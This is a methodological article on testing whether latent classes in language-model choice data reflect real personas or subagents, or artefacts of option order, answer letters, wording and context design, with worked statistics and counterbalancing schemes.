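# Testing latent classes in AI choice data before calling them subagents or personas

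## Latent classes, subagents and personas: the terms and the problem

Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding unobserved groups in categorical data, such as answers to a questionnaire. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced it in 1950, and researchers in psychology and medicine use it to look for types of people, such as patients with different subtypes of depression. Recently, researchers have fitted statistical models from the same family to the choices of large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. The fit sometimes produces several groups of choices, which can easily be read as several personas or subagents inside one system.

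A persona is a recognisable, lasting pattern of character or values that a model displays across different tasks. A subagent is a part of a system that has its own goals or preferences and influences what the whole system does. A group of similar answers is not enough to show either one, because it can also come from the order of the options, the answer letters, the wording of the question or the way the researcher's software read the replies.

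### Forced choices and utilities

Researchers usually start with a forced-choice dataset. They show the model two options, tell it to pick one, and repeat this over many pairs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of states of the world, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They labelled two descriptions Option A and Option B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". One sampled answer to one prompt is a draw. Because draws vary, researchers repeat each question and record how often the model chose one option over the other.

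A utility is a number assigned to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist when the preferences are complete (the chooser can rank any two options or is indifferent between them) and transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). A chooser who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no utility function. Real choices rarely meet these conditions exactly, so statisticians include random noise in their models.

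In the Bradley–Terry model each option i has a score θi, and the probability of choosing i over j is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A single number per option has to account for both the ranking and how firm each choice is.

Mazeika and colleagues used a more flexible relative, the Thurstonian model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each option a mean μ and a variance σ². In every comparison each option's utility is a fresh draw from its own normal distribution, and the higher draw wins:

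P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, x wins 69% of the time. Because each option has its own variance, the model's choices can be less consistent for some options than for others, regardless of where those options rank.

Both models assume that each chooser has one ranking, and they attribute every cycle to noise. Data from Mazeika and colleagues appeared to support that assumption for the largest AI models, where the chance of finding a cycle in a random trio of outcomes fell below 1%. A mixture model instead allows several rankings.

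### The latent class model

A latent class, also called a component, is an unobserved group whose members share one set of response probabilities. The members are units. In psychology a unit is nearly always a person, but with a language model it may be a single draw, a prompt, a whole model or a session, meaning a set of answers that the researcher analyses together as one respondent. (The answers in a session may come from one shared context or from separate fresh ones.)

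*Sparse Latent Class Analysis for Dichotomous Responses* (Xu, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the basic model for yes/no items. Each class k has a share νk, with the shares adding up to one, and every member of class k answers yes to item j with the same probability βjk. The model assumes local independence, meaning that answers to different items are statistically independent within a class. The probability of a string of answers within a class is therefore the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, and its probability in the full data is the average of those products, weighted by the class shares. Fitting the model means finding the shares and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely.

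Local independence is the most important assumption in a latent class model, as a textbook example shows. Of 1,000 people, 52% of those who read journal A also read journal B, against 28% of those who don't read A. This association disappears when the sample is split by education. Among the highly educated, 60% read B whether or not they read A, and among the rest, 20% do. If nobody had recorded education, a latent class model could have recovered two groups that behave just like the two education levels. The model therefore finds some variable that would account for the associations if we knew it. In language model data, that variable may be a set of values or the order of the options.

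For choices between pairs, each class can have its own Bradley–Terry scores instead of a free probability for every item. The rest of the logic is the same.

The analyst cannot observe class membership, so they calculate its probability with Bayes' rule. The posterior probability that a unit belongs to class k is the share of units in class k multiplied by the probability of the unit's answers under k, divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a respondent with probabilities of 10%, 8% and 82% for three classes. Most analysts would assign that person to the third class, with some uncertainty.

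The number of classes is not a parameter that the fit delivers. The analyst fits one class, then two, then three, and compares the results with an information criterion, most often the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

L is the maximised likelihood, p the number of parameters and N the number of units. Adding classes never worsens the fit, so the second term penalises them, and the lowest value is best. Some papers flip the sign, so that the highest value is best, as in *Variable Selection for Latent Class Analysis* (2015). The number of items also limits how many classes the data can support. Four yes/no items have 16 possible answer strings and hence 15 free frequencies. Two classes use 9 parameters, but four would need 19, more than the data can determine.

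Of the 313 published analyses that Sorgente and colleagues reviewed, 77% used BIC. BIC tends to find too few classes in samples under about 300, and the reviewers stress that in practice there is no one true number of classes to find. A less technical problem seems to me to have worse consequences for anyone looking for personas. Only 60.2% of the analyses that reported which models they had compared included the one-class model, and an analyst who doesn't fit that model can't discover that there is only one class.

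## Deciding what unit belongs to a class

Before fitting a latent class model, a researcher has to decide whether the classes will group draws, sessions, prompts or whole models. The same set of answers can be divided in any of these ways, and the software will look for groups of whichever unit it is given. Only some of those groups are relevant to whether one model contains several personas.

### Four possible units

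The largest unit is a whole model. If a researcher gave one questionnaire to the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues studied and found two classes, this would mean there are two types of model, but each model could still have a single, stable ranking. Classes of models are therefore not evidence of several personas inside one model. With only 23 units, using BIC to choose the number of classes may also give too few.

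A class of prompts is a group of questions that a model answers in a similar way. In one group it might choose the option that saves more lives 95% of the time, and in another 50% of the time. A chooser with a single ranking would produce such groups too, because some pairs of options lie far apart in the ranking and others lie close together. Prompt classes describe the questions, and they are most useful for finding a faulty batch, such as ten questions that share the same ambiguous wording.

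The session is the closest equivalent to a person filling in a questionnaire. If sessions fall into classes, knowing how the model answered one question in a session helps predict its other answers in that session. A model that took on one persona for a whole conversation would show this pattern.

In a class of draws, membership can change from one answer to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits a mixture of this kind, in which one of several rankings is selected at random for each comparison. A pattern that lasts for a single answer is too brief to be a persona as defined above. It is also hard to detect. When a model answers immediately, repeated draws from a fixed prompt only give a more precise estimate of how likely it is to choose each option. When it writes out its reasoning first, researchers can also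 compare the arguments, which may differ between draws. Chawla and colleagues suggest analysing the reasoning for independent evidence of the mixture's components.

### Fresh contexts rule out session classes

Suppose a session consists of J questions and the researcher asks each one in a new conversation. The model's weights, the prompts and the settings are the same in every session. Write pj(yj) for the probability of answer yj to question j. Nothing passes from one conversation to another, so the answers are independent and their joint probability is a product:

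P(y1, …, yJ) = p1(y1) × p2(y2) × … × pJ(yJ)

Every session has the same factors. This is the latent class model with one class.

Two classes could not have produced the same data, except in a trivial case. Let the classes have shares ν and 1 − ν, and let βj1 and βj2 be their probabilities of answering yes to question j. The covariance between the answers to questions j and l is then

Cov(yj, yl) = ν(1 − ν)(βj1 − βj2)(βl1 − βl2)

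Independence makes this zero for every pair of questions, so the classes can differ on at most one question. Answers to the other questions then carry no information about class membership, and a single class with the average probability fits equally well.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and one answers yes to each of two questions 90% of the time while the other does so 10% of the time. Each question then gets 50% yes overall. When both questions are asked in the same session, both answers are yes in 41% of sessions, because (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. When each question is asked in a fresh context, the answers are independent, so both are yes 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

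The result holds even if the model contains two personas and one is chosen at random at the start of each conversation. A session of 20 questions would be 20 conversations, each with its own random choice, so the answers would still be independent. Finding no session classes in such data is therefore no evidence against personas.

If a researcher does find classes of sessions, and sampling error doesn't explain them, something must have varied between sessions. The order of the options is an obvious candidate. If some sessions always list the cautious option first and others always list it last, a habit of picking the first option splits the sessions in two. Differences in wording can also split them, as can a model update halfway through data collection or a provider that routes requests to servers running different versions. Chawla and colleagues used models with downloadable weights partly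 because a hosted model's weights, system behaviour or default settings may change over time. Reusing one random seed throughout a session is another risk, since the same random number can then influence every answer.

A simple check is to shuffle the answers across sessions, separately for each question, and fit the model again. Shuffling keeps the proportion of each answer to a question the same but removes any link between answers to different questions. If the original data support more classes than the shuffled data, the researcher should look through the logs for what differed between sessions.

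### Shared contexts allow persistence and carry-over

If the researcher asks all the questions in one conversation, each answer can depend on everything before it:

P(y1, …, yJ) = p(y1) × p(y2 | y1) × … × p(yJ | y1, …, yJ−1)

Session classes are now possible, but an accidental first answer can create them. Suppose the model answers the first question yes or no with equal probability and gives the same answer to the second question 90% of the time. Both answers are yes in 45% of sessions, which looks much like the two persistent classes above. The cause may be only a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text in the session.

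When two sessions have the same weights and opening prompt, only the text that follows can differ between them. Any persona that lasts through one conversation and not another must therefore have entered through words the model happened to sample. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) describes a similar process in theoretical terms, in which examples sampled from a model are added one by one to the context. As the context grows, it is compatible with fewer underlying explanations, and another run can settle on a different one.

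A branching design separates lasting patterns from carry-over between test questions. The researcher lets the model produce an opening stretch of conversation, then makes a copy of it for each question and asks one question in each copy. The answers share the opening, but no answer can influence another. If c is the opening, the joint probability is

P(y1, …, yJ) = Σc P(c) × p1(y1 | c) × … × pJ(yJ | c)

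This has the form of a latent class model, with the openings as the classes. Local independence holds by design, and the researcher can read the openings to see what the members of a class have in common. But this does not show that they share a persona, because an opening that happens to contain many short answers, or many answers of "A", could also affect everything after it.

### De Finetti's theorem

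A good mixture fit may seem to show that a mixture of something exists inside the model. A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti explains why this doesn't follow. A sequence of answers is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged, so that yes, yes, no is exactly as likely as no, yes, yes. De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence has a mixture representation, which Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, write as

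P(x1, …, xn) = ∫ p(θ) × p(x1 | θ) × … × p(xn | θ) dθ

The answers are distributed as if a value of θ were first drawn at random and each answer were then generated independently, given that value. In a latent class model, θ has a few possible values, but the theorem also allows a continuum.

Such a mixture can describe data that a different process produced. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The probability of drawing two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Red then black has a probability of 1/6, and so does black then red. Longer sequences are also exchangeable, meaning that their probability doesn't depend on the order of the colours. By de Finetti's theorem, the draws therefore look as if they came from flipping a coin whose probability of red was picked at random between 0 and 1, with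 every value equally likely.

If each session consists of three draws from a new urn, a latent class model with two equal classes, one drawing red 21% of the time and the other 79%, reproduces the probability of every possible session exactly. An analyst might then report a red persona and a black persona, even though the urn contains no classes or agents and all the persistence comes from carry-over.

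The theorem can fail for finite sequences. If someone draws two balls without replacement from an urn containing one red and one black, the two orders are equally likely, but the second ball is always the other color. No mixture of coins produces this pattern, because mixing can only make repeated flips more alike. A model that balances its answers within a conversation, following a yes with a no, couldn't be represented as a mixture of coins either.

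Repeated draws of one prompt in fresh contexts meet the conditions trivially because they are independent, so θ has just one value. Answers within a shared conversation generally don't meet them, because order matters in language, as *Deep de Finetti* acknowledges. It mentions a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, under which order is irrelevant within groups of observations but not across them. A questionnaire could satisfy at most this weaker condition, since different questions have different probabilities of a yes. Jesson and colleagues assume that the model is exchangeable, or approximates a distribution that is. Researchers with questionnaire data can test the assumption by asking the same questions in different orders and comparing the joint frequencies of the answers.

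In one setting, the mixture is more than a mathematical convenience. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences, each generated entirely by one hidden process picked at random. An ideal transformer trained this way predicts the next symbol by weighing the possible processes according to how well they explain the sequence so far, and a real one does so approximately. The same holds when each symbol depends on the one before, in which case the hidden process is a table of transition probabilities. So sequences that aren't exchangeable can still give rise to a mixture, though its components are different.

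Even when a network represents a latent variable, that variable need not be an agent. It can be the topic of a text, for example. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues trained a small transformer on 10,000 artificial documents, each a random mix of five topics. A simple classifier using the network's internal state identified the main topic of 83% of documents, compared with 87% for a standard topic model.

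### One comparison per draw

Many preference datasets contain one comparison per fresh context. These data amount to a table of pairwise probabilities, and each unit's class membership is reflected in only one comparison.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what one answer per annotator leaves undetermined. The paper is about human annotators, but the mathematics applies to any unit. Suppose the two answers are coded as +1 and −1, and the overall split is 50/50. Every annotator may be tossing a coin, half may always answer +1 and the other half always −1, or nobody may have a preference and the format forces them to invent one. A single answer per annotator fits all three cases equally well, however many annotators there are.

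A researcher can measure the persistent part of the disagreement by collecting two answers from each annotator. It equals the covariance between the first and second answers. It is also twice the gap between how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator disagrees with themselves. In the earlier example with classes at 90% and 10%, answers from two different sessions disagree 50% of the time and two answers from the same session disagree 18% of the time, so the gap is 32 points and the persistent part is 0.64. To find the forced answers, the researcher has to let respondents abstain. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule based on single answers distinguished the three cases at close to chance, and only repeats combined with abstention identified all of them reliably.

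When the repeat test is run on a language model in fresh contexts with fixed prompts, the covariance between repeats is zero by construction. In a shared context, the model can copy its earlier answer, which inflates the covariance. The branching design avoids both problems because the repeats share an opening, but neither repeat's context includes the other's answer.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that when types are hidden, even the average utility cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons. Suppose half of the units favour x by a utility gap of 10 and the other half favour y by a gap of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, x wins about 63% of the time. If the first gap were 100, x would still win about 63% of the time, but the average gap in favour of x would rise from 4.5 to 49.5.

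A mixture can be fitted to one comparison per draw because the likelihood that Chawla and colleagues use depends only on how often each item beat each other item. Knowing which answers came together would not change it. The components come entirely from the pattern across pairs and the assumption that each component follows a Bradley–Terry model with added noise. It remains uncertain which component an individual draw belongs to. If x wins 80% of the time in one component and 40% in another, equally common one, a win for x raises the probability of the first component only from 50% to 67%.

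The pattern across pairs can determine the components only if the model is identifiable. This means that no two settings of its parameters give the same probabilities for the data, unless they differ only in how the components are labeled. If the model is not identifiable, two different sets of "personas" may fit equally well, even with unlimited data.

The best-known results concern full rankings. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, gives every item a positive strength. It draws the top item with probability proportional to strength, then draws the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of k such models is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. For two components, three alternatives are therefore too few, and they proved that four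 are enough.

They point to Gormley and Murphy, who fitted four components to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the components as voting blocs. The negative result applies to four components when there are fewer than eight alternatives, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result: with m ≥ 6 alternatives, the model is generically identifiable for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! components. This means that some parameter values still can't be identified, but they form a set of measure zero, so a value picked at random would almost never be one of them. The bound allows two components with six alternatives and six with eight.

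A full ranking contains several choices that are known to come from the same component. Separate pairwise comparisons contain less information because two of them may come from different components, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*. They proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is still generically identifiable with five or more items. Four items are too few because they give only six pairwise probabilities, while the mixture has seven parameters (three free scores for each component and one share). Five items give ten probabilities for nine parameters.

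This theorem covers only two components. It assumes that the data come from a Bradley–Terry mixture and that the researcher knows every pairwise probability exactly. In their September 2026 review, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues still describe much of the wider problem as open. Chawla and colleagues allow up to five components, but support this with simulations rather than a proof.

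Data with several comparisons per unit are much easier to work with. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) cites a result by Oh and Shah that pairwise comparisons can identify a mixture under certain conditions. Their method requires several comparisons known to come from the same component.

### One noisy utility or several rankings

Identifiability doesn't settle whether a model has several rankings or one noisy utility, because the two descriptions can be equivalent. In a random utility model, each option receives a random utility and the option with the highest utility is chosen. Any probability distribution over rankings is a model of this kind. If the top item in each randomly drawn ranking of n items gets a utility of n, the next n − 1, and so on down to 1, the choices are exactly those the ranking implies. Conversely, any random utility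 model without ties gives a distribution over rankings, because the utilities in each draw put the options in order.

If the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y are equally likely, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two times out of three. One person may call this three subagents with transitive preferences, and another may call it a single utility with noise correlated across options. A third explanation involves no ranking, only a separate weighted coin for each pair. With one comparison per draw, all three give identical data. If the same draw of the ranking determined all three comparisons in a unit, the ranking mixture would never produce a cycle within that unit, while the separate coins would produce one in a third of units.

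The dispute therefore depends on what each side assumes about the noise. Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" narrowly, to mean a fixed score for each option plus independent noise from one common distribution. Fang and colleagues explain that the Plackett–Luce model is an example, with noise from a Gumbel distribution. Data can rule out this narrow family, but data that favour a mixture of rankings cannot thereby rule out random utility in general. Chawla and colleagues accept that correlated noise and several components are indistinguishable without an explicit model of the correlations.

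Unequal noise can put a model outside the narrow family, even without correlation. A common test for the family is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Suppose three options in the Thurstonian model have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 9.9. The top option beats the middle one 99% of the time but the bottom one only 74% of the time. This violates the condition, even though there is a single ranking of the means and all the noise is independent.

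Describing a model's choices with random utilities is also too easy to count as evidence that its preferences are stable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) translates a model's token probabilities into random utilities and treats stable preferences as a further restriction to test, because the architecture doesn't guarantee them.

### Choosing the unit and the context

The unit should be whatever the pattern is supposed to stay constant within. A claim about personas that persist for a conversation needs sessions as units, and a claim about differences between AI products needs models. The choice of unit also determines the context design.

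| Claim | Unit | Context design |
|---|---|---|
| The model is firm or undecided on a question | Draw | Same prompt, repeated in fresh contexts |
| Some questions get different treatment from others | Prompt | Many fresh draws of each prompt |
| The model settles into one of several patterns for a conversation | Session | One sampled opening per session, each question in its own copy |
| Early answers change later ones | Session | One shared conversation, questions in random order |
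| Models differ in their values | Model | Same prompts and fresh contexts for every model |

Each unit then has to supply several answers. Two are enough to detect persistence, but fitting two classes to yes/no items takes at least three, and a fourth provides the degrees of freedom to test the fit.

Researchers whose dataset has one fresh comparison per draw can still report the pairwise probabilities and compare how well different statistical models predict them. They should describe any components as a way of summarising those probabilities. To claim that the AI stays in one component from one answer to the next, they would need to collect new data.

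## Building a counterbalanced set of choices

A language model's choice between two options can depend on which one comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models judge pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from The Guardian. Longer summaries tended to win, so the researchers first made all the summaries about the same length. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The lowest rate was for GPT-OSS-120b and the highest for DeepSeek-V3.1.

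A high reversal rate doesn't prove that a judge favours a position. A judge that tossed a fair coin would also reverse half its verdicts, but it would pick the first position both times as often as it picked the second both times. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured position was the one next to the article.

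In other tasks, which position is favored depends on the model. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate texts on a five-point scale and rotated the order of the scores in the prompt. Without a position habit, each position would get 20% of the choices. On one dataset, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 17% of the time and the first 28%. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) reports that reversing the options in questions about images changed 3.5% to 36% of answers on most datasets and 30% to 45% on MMMU, a set of exam questions.

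Stronger models are less affected by the order of the options, but can still favor the first one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first room. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose mostly by price and amenities, but its fitted preference for the first room was still statistically significant. For two otherwise identical rooms, the fitted model implies that Gemini would pick the second about 8% of the time in one run and 5% in the other.

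### Deciding which factors to vary

A format factor is any feature of a question that should not change a preference. Common ones are the order of the options, the answer letters, the wording, the language, the placement of background text and the means of access, such as a chat app or a programming interface. Counterbalancing a factor means presenting every item equally often at each of the factor's levels.

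Some changes that look like formatting also change the content of a choice. When Reusens and colleagues cut a description of the hotel club's breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama 3.3 70B's implied willingness to pay for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. That could be a framing effect, but the shorter text also describes fewer benefits. Similarly, two of the four wordings that Chawla and colleagues used for choosing the funnier joke assign the model the role of a professional comedian. A comedian may have different taste in jokes, so a class that followed this wording might reflect the assigned role. Role instructions belong in a separate experiment, and even ordinary paraphrases need to be tested for equivalent meaning.

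Researchers can hold other settings fixed, such as whether the model may declare a tie, as long as they record them. Zarei and colleagues compared prompts with and without an "Equal" option. When a judge named a winner under both, its verdict changed in 10% to 24% of comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the new option, yet with the article first, its share of verdicts for the first summary rose from 76% to 85%. For the two judges that reason before answering, much of the change was ordinary variation, since 11% to 15% of their verdicts also changed between identical calls. For the other two, less than 5% of verdicts changed between identical calls, so the prompt probably caused most of the change.

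A tie option helps identify answers that the format forced. It can also change the remaining answers, so researchers should run the full set of questions both with and without it, and analyse the two sets of answers separately.

### Separating letters from positions

In the summary experiment, the first summary always had the label A, so a habit of choosing the first position and a habit of choosing the letter A would produce the same data. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Moving the article reversed the favoured position for three of the four judges while the letters stayed in place, so a preference for a letter can't be the whole explanation there. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values, cites one experiment in which letters mattered more than positions and other work that reports position effects.

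Crossing the two factors separates them. For a choice between x and y, there are four versions:

| | x listed first | y listed first |
|---|---|---|
| **x has the letter A** | A: x, B: y | B: y, A: x |
| **x has the letter B** | B: x, A: y | A: y, B: x |

If the model has a position bias, x will win more often in the left column. If it tends to pick the letter A, x will win more often in the top row.

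An alternative is to draw the letters at random, but the timing of the draw matters. Chawla and colleagues' published algorithm draws two random letters for each pair of items, and each item keeps its letter in both orders and all four wordings. Swapping the order therefore doesn't cancel a preference for one of the letters.

Suppose a model has no preference among x, y and z, but 70% of the time it picks the option whose label comes earlier in the alphabet. If the labels are drawn at random once for each pair, x may get the earlier label against y, y against z, and z against x. Each option then beats the next 70% of the time, so the choices form a cycle that comes only from the labels. Random labelling would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios.

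Chawla and colleagues begin their case for several rankings with violations of transitivity. They found that the violations persisted within each combination of wording and order, but the letters were the same in all those subsets. They mention that the test could be repeated with the letters held fixed, but did not run it. The strength of the letter effect therefore can't be determined from these data. Running each pair with its letters both ways round would measure the effect, and drawing new letters for every call would at least stop it from favouring the same item throughout.

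### Full crossing, random assignment and Latin squares

A fully crossed design includes every combination of factor levels, so two orders, two letter assignments and four wordings give 16 versions of each question. It can reveal interactions for individual questions, such as an order effect that appears under only one wording, but each extra factor multiplies the number of model calls.

With random assignment, the researcher picks a version by chance for each call. This works with any number of calls but leaves some imbalance. If each pair gets ten calls, there is an 11% chance that one of the two orders will come up at least eight times. If a model has no preference between the options but picks whichever is listed first 80% of the time, then with an 8–2 split it would be expected to pick the option listed first more often in 68% of calls, instead of 50%.

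Over many questions these errors largely average out. Xu and colleagues compared exactly balanced orders with random ones, using ten readings per text, and measured how well the average scores matched human ratings. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they found no statistically detectable difference between balanced and random orders. Among the models that benefited from varying the order, about two-thirds of the improvement came with the first three orders and 85% with the first five. These results concern average scores, but a latent class model depends on associations between answers, which can be misleading even when every average is correct.

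A Latin square is a table in which each level appears once in every row and once in every column. To use one with four wordings, a researcher divides the questions into four blocks and the sessions into four groups. Within each group, every block has a different wording, and across the groups, every block appears in all four wordings. Each session then includes every question once instead of four times, but the design can't fully separate the effect of a wording from interactions between sessions and blocks.

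Even perfect balance doesn't guarantee that averaging removes the bias. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order term b to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj ± b)))

The sign is plus when i comes first and minus when it comes second. Suppose three options have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and b is 2. Averaged over both orders, each option beats the next one down 74% of the time. A plain Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two rates predicts that the top option beats the bottom one 89% of the time, but the true average is 94%. No single set of scores fits all three rates, even though the AI has one ranking and a constant bias toward the first option shown.

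A mixture model could fit an extra component to the order effect. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the order effect together with the scores instead of averaging over the two orders. This requires data that record the order of every comparison. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out that averaging also makes a model that always picks the same slot look neutral.

### How assignment can create false classes

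Suppose a model picks the first option 80% of the time and has no preference about risk. A researcher asks it to choose between a risky and a safe option on ten items per session. The risky option always comes first in half the sessions and always second in the other half. Each item appears equally often in both orders, so the design is balanced and the overall rate of risky choices is 50%.

Within the two halves, however, the rates are 80% and 20%. By the covariance formula for two equal classes, the covariance between any two items is

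0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.09

Each answer has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.36. A latent class model would find a risk-seeking class and a risk-averse class of equal size. It would also assign most sessions to one class with high probability, but this does not rule out an artefact. For example, a session with eight risky choices out of ten is 4,096 times as likely under the risk-seeking class as under the risk-averse class, so its posterior probability of belonging to the risk-seeking class is above 99.9%.

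To see what went wrong, let oj be +1 if the risky option comes first on item j and −1 if it comes second. The probability of a risky choice is then 0.5 + 0.3oj. Once the orders are fixed, the answers are independent, so any covariance between items j and l must come from the orders:

Cov(yj, yl) = 0.09 × Cov(oj, ol)

If the researcher tosses a separate coin for every item in every session, the covariance between the orders is zero. The model is just as biased as before, but its bias no longer links one answer to another, so the covariance between the answers is also zero and one class fits the data.

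Fixed questionnaires, or booklets, bring the problem back. Suppose the researcher prepares two booklets. Booklet 1 puts the risky option first on odd-numbered items and second on even-numbered ones, and Booklet 2 does the opposite.

| Assignment | Risky choices, odd items | Risky choices, even items | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order throughout a session | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20%, matching the odd items | Risk-seeking and risk-averse |
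| Separate coin for each item and session | 50% | 50% | One |
| Booklet 1 | 80% | 20% | First of two mirrored profiles |
| Booklet 2 | 20% | 80% | Second of two mirrored profiles |

With the booklets, two odd-numbered items have a covariance of +0.09, and an odd-numbered and an even-numbered item have a covariance of −0.09. If the odd-numbered items were about money and the even-numbered ones about health, the analyst might report one persona that gambles with money but protects its health, and another that does the reverse. Mirrored profiles that match the booklets are a strong sign of an order effect.

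Adding booklets may not solve this, even if every covariance is zero. Suppose there are three items and four booklets. In one booklet, the risky option comes first on all three items, and in each of the others it comes first on only one, a different item each time. Across the four booklets, the order on one item doesn't predict the order on any other. But the orders on any two items together determine the third, and a latent class model can detect this pattern because it uses complete strings of answers. The same can happen when many sessions reuse the rows of one Latin square. Generating a new assignment for each session avoids this problem.

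Requiring exactly five of the ten items in each session to put the risky option first is nearly harmless. It makes the orders slightly negatively related and gives the answers a correlation of −0.04. Choosing each item's order by a separate coin flip avoids this correlation.

Reusens and colleagues fitted a single set of preferences to each model because they reasoned that a fixed configuration produces choices from one distribution. Changing the format from session to session creates several distributions, even if the AI has no stable differences in preference.

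### Several options and questions in sequence

Swapping is enough for two options, but five options have 120 possible orders. Xu and colleagues use ten of them: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1) and the five rotations of the reversed list. Every option then appears exactly twice in every position. This method uses 2n orders for n options, which for three options is all six possible orders.

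The rotations alone put each option in every position once. This cancels a position bias exactly only if the bias is additive, meaning that a position adds the same amount to any option placed there. Rotations also leave each option's neighbours mostly unchanged. In the ten orders for five options, option 1 is sometimes next to 2 or 5 but never next to 3 or 4. If the model compares each option with the one before it, some comparisons never occur. Drawing at random from all 120 orders removes this restriction.

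When several questions share a conversation, an answer may also depend on the question just before it. A Williams design orders the questions so that, across all sequences, each one immediately follows every other equally often. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* calls this balance for first-order carryover. For n questions, the design needs n sequences if n is even and 2n if n is odd.

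MRC CBU's *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects* gives a simple method. Number the questions, write out all the rotations of the list, and rearrange each one by taking its positions in the order 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1 and so on. If n is odd, add the reverse of every sequence. For four questions the result is:

- 1, 2, 4, 3
- 2, 3, 1, 4
- 3, 4, 2, 1
- 4, 1, 3, 2

Each question appears once in every position, and each of the 12 possible steps from one question to the next occurs once. For longer lists, the function in R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* builds the sequences.

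A Williams design balances only which question comes immediately before each one, but a language model can read the whole conversation, so an answer to question 1 may still affect question 4 several turns later. Reusing the same sequences can also produce a latent class for each group of sessions that had the same carry-over, as booklets can. Renumbering the questions at random before each new set of n or 2n sessions breaks up these groups and keeps the balance. The branching design avoids carry-over between questions.

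### The cost of a full design

Fifty items form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. With two orders, two letter assignments, four wordings and ten draws of each version, a full design takes

1,225 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 196,000 calls

That is 160 calls per pair. If the budget doesn't allow it, some cuts do much less damage than others.

| Change to the full design | Calls | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two draws per version instead of ten | 39,200 | Precision: the standard error of a 50% rate for one pair rises from about 4 to 9 points |
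| One random wording for each combination of order and letters | 49,000 | Wording effects on individual pairs |
| A random half of the pairs | About 98,000 | Seven-eighths of the trios in which all three pairs are observed |
| One order per pair | 98,000 | A clean separation of order effects from several rankings |

Researchers should cut repeated draws first, because they add no new contrast between formats. How many to keep depends on the model. In the repeat test by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts between identical calls, so two draws would be nearly as informative as ten. GPT-OSS-120b changed 12% to 15%. A pilot with 50 pairs and three draws of each version would show how often the model being studied changes its verdicts.

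Next, the researcher can assign the wordings at random instead of crossing them with every other factor, and still measure each wording's average effect across the 1,225 pairs. With two draws per version as well, the total falls to 9,800 calls, or eight per pair. Eight calls are too few to support confident statements about any single pair, but may be enough for a model that combines all the pairs.

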